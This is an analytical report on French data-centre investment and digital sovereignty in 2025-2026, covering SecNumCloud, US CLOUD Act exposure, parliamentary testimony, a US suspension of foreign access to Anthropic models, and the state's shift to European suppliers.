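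Digital Realty was among the first to start building. By May 2025 work had begun on its €300 million data centre in Marseille, and it had a building permit for the €2 billion campus at Dugny, north of Paris. Digital Realty had confirmed both projects only three months after the AI summit, so it had probably been preparing them for some time. Both are much smaller than the 2026 projects.

Among the very large projects, the MGX campus at Fouju, south-east of Paris, had made the most visible progress. In January 2026 its developers signed the first fast-track connection agreement with RTE. They plan to open the first phase in 2028 and reach 1.4 GW by 2030. On 1 June 2026 Business France described the campus as under construction, but four days later an AFP article in Terra Daily, *France's data centre ambitions bump up against rural fears*, still called it a planned facility.

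Two other projects have earlier deadlines. Nebius planned to open the first phase of its computing centre at Béthune, on the site of a former Bridgestone tyre factory, in 2026 and to reach full capacity in 2027. It has the earliest published completion date of the six large data-centre pledges of 2026. EDF and the French data-centre company OpCore planned to begin operating in 2027 at Montereau, another fast-track site, on the land of an old power station. That project may show how quickly the fast-track procedure works, but it is not foreign investment.

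SoftBank appears to have made progress in November 2026, when a Chinese newswire reported that France had given fast-track status to one of its projects, a 1.3 GW data centre. The one-sentence report, in Eastmoney's *软银在法国获得1.3吉瓦数据中心项目的快速通道地位* (2026), omits the site. It is also unclear whether "fast-track status" means RTE's procedure, which the regulator approved for sites of up to 1 GW, or the new planning status. Either would shorten the wait without providing finance or customers.

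Officials and investors had warned in June that the grid and permits could delay the projects, Chang reported. Local opposition could also delay them. AFP's report on Boursorama, *En France, l'arrivée d'énormes centres de données bouscule les territoires* (2026), found people in the areas chosen for giant data centres divided between enthusiasm and hostility. Fouju, a village of 650 inhabitants, expects a campus that could cost €50 billion. The regional environmental authority called its scale "extraordinary", which worried some residents, while others hoped the village would benefit economically. Under the new planning status, the state can issue the building permit itself only if the local authority agrees, so it could not simply overrule a place like Fouju.

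## Foreign investment and digital sovereignty

Most of the money for the large data centres comes from abroad, yet Macron wants Europe to depend less on foreign technology. At a Franco-German summit in Berlin on 18 November 2025, he said that Europe refused to be a "vassal" of American and Chinese technology companies. He called for a "European preference", starting with what governments buy. Daily Sabah's *Macron urges Europe to cut reliance on US, Chinese tech giants* (2025) reported that he also said Europe could not hand its economy or the running of its democracy to the "Magnificent Seven", the largest American technology companies. Two of the seven, Microsoft and Amazon, had made large pledges at Versailles the year before, and a third, Nvidia, is a partner in the campus at Fouju.

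Nine months earlier, at the AI summit in Paris, Macron had explained how he reconciles the two positions. In *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle* (Macron, 2025), he welcomed the "great US players" in the audience and asked investors to choose France and Europe for AI. He also urged European companies to "buy European", while assuring his guests that he had nothing against American or Asian products. He said that customers in the United States, China and India prefer a good product made at home, and that Europeans should do the same. As an example, he cited an agreement that Peugeot and Citroën had just reached with Mistral.

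On this view, foreign companies may invest and build in France while European companies get more of the orders. The two aims are compatible when a foreign company mainly brings money, but they conflict when it sells cloud services or AI to French customers, as Microsoft and Amazon do.

At his joint appearance with Son in June 2026, Macron said that SoftBank's sites would turn French energy into AI capacity for the world and help Europe catch up in computing. He named projects in semiconductors, critical minerals, steel and health as strategic for French independence, and listed data centres separately. The distinction was less clear in the official press kit, Choose France's *9e édition du Sommet* (2026), which made "sovereign" energy and digital transitions a theme of the day.

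### Four questions about a data centre

David Amiel, the minister for public accounts, told a parliamentary inquiry in May 2026 that sovereignty is the ability to make one's own law and does not require self-sufficiency. He listed the dangers as foreign laws that reach into France, a sudden cut-off of a service and a sudden price rise. He added that a supplier could be reassuring on one of these and less so on another, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 46* (2026). For a data centre, four separate questions are useful: where the machines are, who owns them, whose law applies to the data, and who supplies the chips, software and AI models.

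Which laws apply to data depends on the company that holds it as well as where it is stored. The CLOUD Act of March 2018 lets US authorities demand data from companies under American jurisdiction even if it is stored in another country, as ActuIA's *Sensitive data and Cloud Act* explains. Microsoft says a request for the content of a customer's files requires a judge's approval and probable cause to expect evidence of a serious crime. American intelligence agencies can also use the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which limits what companies may disclose about the requests they receive.

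France's main protection is SecNumCloud, a security qualification for cloud services from the national cybersecurity agency, Anssi. To qualify, a service must, among other conditions, be protected from non-European law, which in effect excludes American providers and their subsidiaries, according to PYMNTS's *France Moves Health Data Hub to Domestic Cloud Provider* (2026). A 2024 law requires this kind of protection for the state's sensitive data, though the government did not publish the decree applying it until April 2026.

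American companies can still supply the technology. Google accepts that it can never qualify, because it is an American company with American capital. It has instead provided its technology to S3NS, a cloud company that Thales controls. Google has an observer's seat at S3NS, without a vote or veto. S3NS obtained the qualification in December 2025, after five years of work. Orange and Capgemini have created a similar company, Bleu, which uses Microsoft's technology.

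These arrangements put a French company in charge of the data, but it still relies on an American one for the technology and its development. *Toward European Digital Sovereignty* (Chimits, Lebaudy and Vauchelle, 2026) warns that a cloud made from American components remains exposed to decisions in Washington even when Europeans operate it. SecNumCloud therefore protects much better against a demand for data than against a supplier's withdrawal.

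The four questions give different answers for the projects that Macron has welcomed:

| Project | Where the machines stand | Who owns or develops it | Whose law can reach the data | Who supplies the technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's French data centres | Paris and Marseille areas, with a campus planned in Alsace | Microsoft (US) | French, EU and US law | Microsoft's cloud software; models from OpenAI, Mistral and others |
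| SoftBank's sites | Northern France | SoftBank (Japan), with Sesterce (France) at Bosquel | French and EU law, plus US law if an American cloud company uses them | Schneider Electric (France) for building modules; chips and models not announced |
| Fouju campus | South-east of Paris | MGX (UAE), Bpifrance and Mistral (France), Nvidia (US) | French and EU law, plus US law for any American cloud company that uses it | Probably Nvidia for chips; Mistral for at least some models |
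| SAP's planned cloud region | Three sites in the Paris region | SAP (Germany) | Protected from non-European law if it obtains SecNumCloud | SAP's business software; chips not announced |

All four projects are in France, so location does not distinguish them. SAP's project offers the clearest legal protection but is much smaller than the others. SAP plans to spend about €100 million in the first three years, while SoftBank's first phase is 450 times as large. Of the very large campuses, Fouju has the strongest French participation.

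### What Microsoft said under oath

On 10 June 2025 a Senate inquiry into public purchasing asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's legal director, to guarantee that the company would never pass French citizens' data to foreign authorities without French agreement. "No, I can't guarantee that," he replied, according to Pixel Envy's *French Data Under U.S. Firms Is Not Protected From U.S. Government Access*. ActuIA also quotes Microsoft's representatives as saying, "If we are compelled, we provide the data."

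In May 2026 a National Assembly inquiry tried to find out how American law, which could require companies to hand over French data, is applied in practice. Corine de Bilbao, the president of Microsoft France, testified that the company had never disclosed a French public-sector customer's data to a foreign authority. She knew of one case involving a private company in the past three years. She said Microsoft contests requests from foreign authorities in court and cannot provide readable data when the customer alone holds the encryption keys.

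The inquiry's rapporteur then asked whether Microsoft would have a legal duty to hand over data once a judge had upheld a request. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2026) shows that she and the chairman, Philippe Latombe, asked several times without getting a yes or no. De Bilbao said she was not a specialist and offered a written answer. Google's representative answered more directly that his company cooperates with judges in the countries where it operates. Amazon's representative said the company had never given the US government data belonging to companies or governments outside the United States. Latombe doubted that the companies could give such exact counts when some American requests are secret. Google said it could publish only a range, such as 0 to 500.

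If the companies' figures are right, American authorities rarely obtain a French customer's data in this way. Customers can reduce the risk further by keeping their own encryption keys. But encryption is no help if the US government orders a company to stop providing the service.

### The suspension of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, eleven days after the Versailles summit, the US government gave such an order to Anthropic, an American AI company. Citing national security, the government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest and most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Newsday (2026) reported that Anthropic took both offline to comply, although it did not think the potential security problem justified the order.

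In parliament the following week, Albertini (2026), in *Intelligence artificielle française et européenne*, asked what sovereign alternatives France could rely on if a foreign power cut off access to AI models again. Roland Lescure, the economy minister, replied that the order had made companies everywhere, including American ones, do without the models. Many of Anthropic's own employees were foreigners and could no longer use Mythos. Lescure expected Washington to have to revise the decision within days, and promised more investment in French and European AI.

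The French AI and Digital Council, an advisory body, treated the order as proof that the "kill switch" was no longer hypothetical. It concluded in *Dependence Day?* (2026) that having data and computing on French soil might help France negotiate with Washington, but would not stop Washington from cutting off an American service. A data centre near Marseille could have had all the electricity and chips it needed and still lost access to Fable 5. A customer using Mistral's models would have been unaffected, at least until it needed more American chips. Washington already restricts exports of Nvidia's best chips as part of its rivalry with China.

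Macron raised the issue of access to American AI at the G7 summit in Evian on 17 June, after a lunch with the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. He said it was good that American officials recognised the dangers of advanced AI, but called their reaction "strictly nationalist". He had forcefully urged the United States to share its best AI, and warned that American companies could lose value if access to their products could be switched off like a light. France would also put more money into its own AI industry in case cooperation broke down. His argument relied on the value of foreign customers to American companies, so buying more European products could strengthen it as much as hosting more data centres.

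At VivaTech the same week, Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, described sovereignty as "openness from a position of strength", Davies reports in *France and Germany call for European AI sovereignty at VivaTech*. This is close to Macron's position, but the suspension had shown that neither country had much strength in the most advanced models.

### The state as a buyer

The French state can apply a European preference most directly to its own purchases. Its health data platform shows how long a change can take. In 2019 the state gave the hosting contract to Microsoft without a competitive tender. France's data protection authority then refused to approve a permanent transfer of the full dataset because of American law. In April 2026 the platform chose Scaleway, a French cloud company, after assessing it against more than 350 technical criteria. The platform is due to move to Scaleway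 between late 2026 and early 2027, at least seven years after the decision to use Microsoft.

Days after the Anthropic suspension, the government announced that the domestic intelligence agency would replace Palantir, an American data-analysis company, with the French company ChapsVision. French intelligence had used Palantir's software since 2016, according to Stetler (2026). Palantir also appears on Choose France's map of investments announced at the summits between 2018 and 2025. Dropping Palantir as a supplier after welcoming its investment fits the distinction between foreign investors and suppliers that Macron's speeches imply.

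The French government treated Oracle, an American software company, the same way. On 20 May 2026 Amiel announced that the state's main purchasing body, Ugap, would stop selling Oracle software through its dedicated contract, except for renewals. On 1 June the Versailles list included Oracle's new Paris office, which the company wants to make a centre for AI, and its expanding cloud business in France.

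The government is also replacing Zoom and Microsoft Teams with Visio, a video-calling service it developed. More than 200,000 public employees had access to it by May 2026, and it is due to become the only permitted service by 2027. Amiel said officials would secretly keep using foreign tools if the French ones were worse. The state is therefore testing an AI assistant with 10,000 employees, using Mistral's models on a cloud with the SecNumCloud qualification. This arrangement covers location, law and the supply of models, though not necessarily chips.

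These changes have left most of the state's dependence on Microsoft in place. About 90% of its spending on office software still goes to suppliers outside Europe, above all Microsoft. Cyrielle Chatelain, the rapporteur of the National Assembly inquiry, found that France Travail, the public employment service, spent 83% of its 2025 cloud budget on three American suppliers. At CNAF, the family benefits agency, American hosts took nearly 98%. But services with the SecNumCloud qualification won about half of central government's orders under Ugap's main cloud contract that year. The largest American providers lost market share under that contract, but their sales grew because the state was buying much more cloud computing.

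French government purchases can give European suppliers only limited support. The state spends about €4.3 billion a year on digital products and services, while the companies in the CAC 40, France's main share index, spend about €47 billion. A European preference that covered other governments' purchases would create a larger market, but EU countries first have to agree on what counts as European. France has proposed criteria such as a company's headquarters, its staff in Europe and the share of value it creates there. Headquarters alone would be a poor test. The rapporteur noted that one study had counted VMware, an American company, as European because of its Irish head office.

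France has also failed to persuade the EU to adopt cloud rules as strict as its own. Chimits and colleagues report that the Netherlands, Sweden, Finland and Ireland worked to weaken criteria that would have excluded the largest American providers. Some countries consider American cybersecurity the best available and fear Chinese and Russian attacks more than American law. In their view, a strict European preference could make their data less safe.

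### Foreign money under a sovereign label

Critics of the data-centre policy object first to foreign ownership. In February 2025 an opposition deputy, Lopez-Liguori, in *Souveraineté en matière d'intelligence artificielle*, accused Macron of begging the Emiratis and Canadians for €109 billion. The inquiry found that specialised French or European data-centre companies held only 9% of the nearly 15 GW of grid capacity that projects had reserved. Stetler presents what appears to be the same figure as the European share of investment, and attributes it to the Senate. This overstates the finding, because the 9% excludes French energy companies and property developers that have reserved power but do not specialise in data centres.

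The critics' stronger argument is that even a French-owned data centre does little for independence if it rents its capacity to Amazon, Microsoft or Google. Cyrielle Chatelain thinks this is likely because many developers mainly want to profit from land and a grid connection, and the largest American companies can pay the most for both. At Digital Realty's sites in Marseille, 60 to 70% of the customers are non-European. Son has said that SoftBank is working closely with a large cloud company, but he has not named it. If it is American, data at SoftBank's sites could still be subject to American law, even with a Japanese owner and French electricity.

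The Observatoire des multinationales' *Behind the data center boom in France* (2026) argues that a policy pursued in the name of digital sovereignty mainly benefits American technology and finance companies. French builders and electricity companies get some of the work, but in its view France becomes more firmly fixed in a subordinate position in an industry that American companies control. The criticism concerns the supply of technology as well as ownership, and the suspension in June strengthened it.

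The government replies that France does not have to choose between openness and independence. Lebec, a deputy who supports Macron, called that a false choice in *Sommet Choose France* (2026), and Lescure answered that industrial, energy and digital sovereignty "don't happen by accident". His example of sovereign data was a €500 million investment by Thésée Datacenter near Paris. But Thésée is not on the summit's list of foreign investors, so the example is weak evidence that foreign investment brings sovereignty.

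The government's better argument is that France needs computing capacity at home if its own companies are to develop and run AI there, and that Europe has struggled to pay for it. Anne Le Hénanff, the minister for AI, told the inquiry that French start-ups struggle to raise €100 million to €300 million, and that investors from outside Europe then take over. The large campuses cost many times more. Refusing foreign money could therefore leave Mistral renting computers in another country, with no improvement in supply.

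French partners strengthen the case for some projects. Schneider Electric's factory cluster with SoftBank would give France a larger role in making data-centre equipment, though not the chips. At Fouju, Bpifrance's stake gives the state part ownership, and Mistral's part in the venture could give a French AI company the computing it needs. Neither the stake nor Mistral's involvement helps customers who use American services elsewhere on the campus. It is less certain that hosting the machines gives France bargaining power, since the US government could stop an American service without physical access to the site.

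France could attach conditions to the support it offers data-centre projects. Its data-centre task force helps 57 companies, half of them non-European, and does not rank their projects by who will operate the sites. Latombe wanted to reserve the status of project of major national interest for European companies, but the final law left it open to all. A milder condition would be to reserve part of each fast-tracked site for European customers. This would let the state keep the foreign investment, but it would make the sites less attractive to the American cloud companies that many developers are counting on to fill them.
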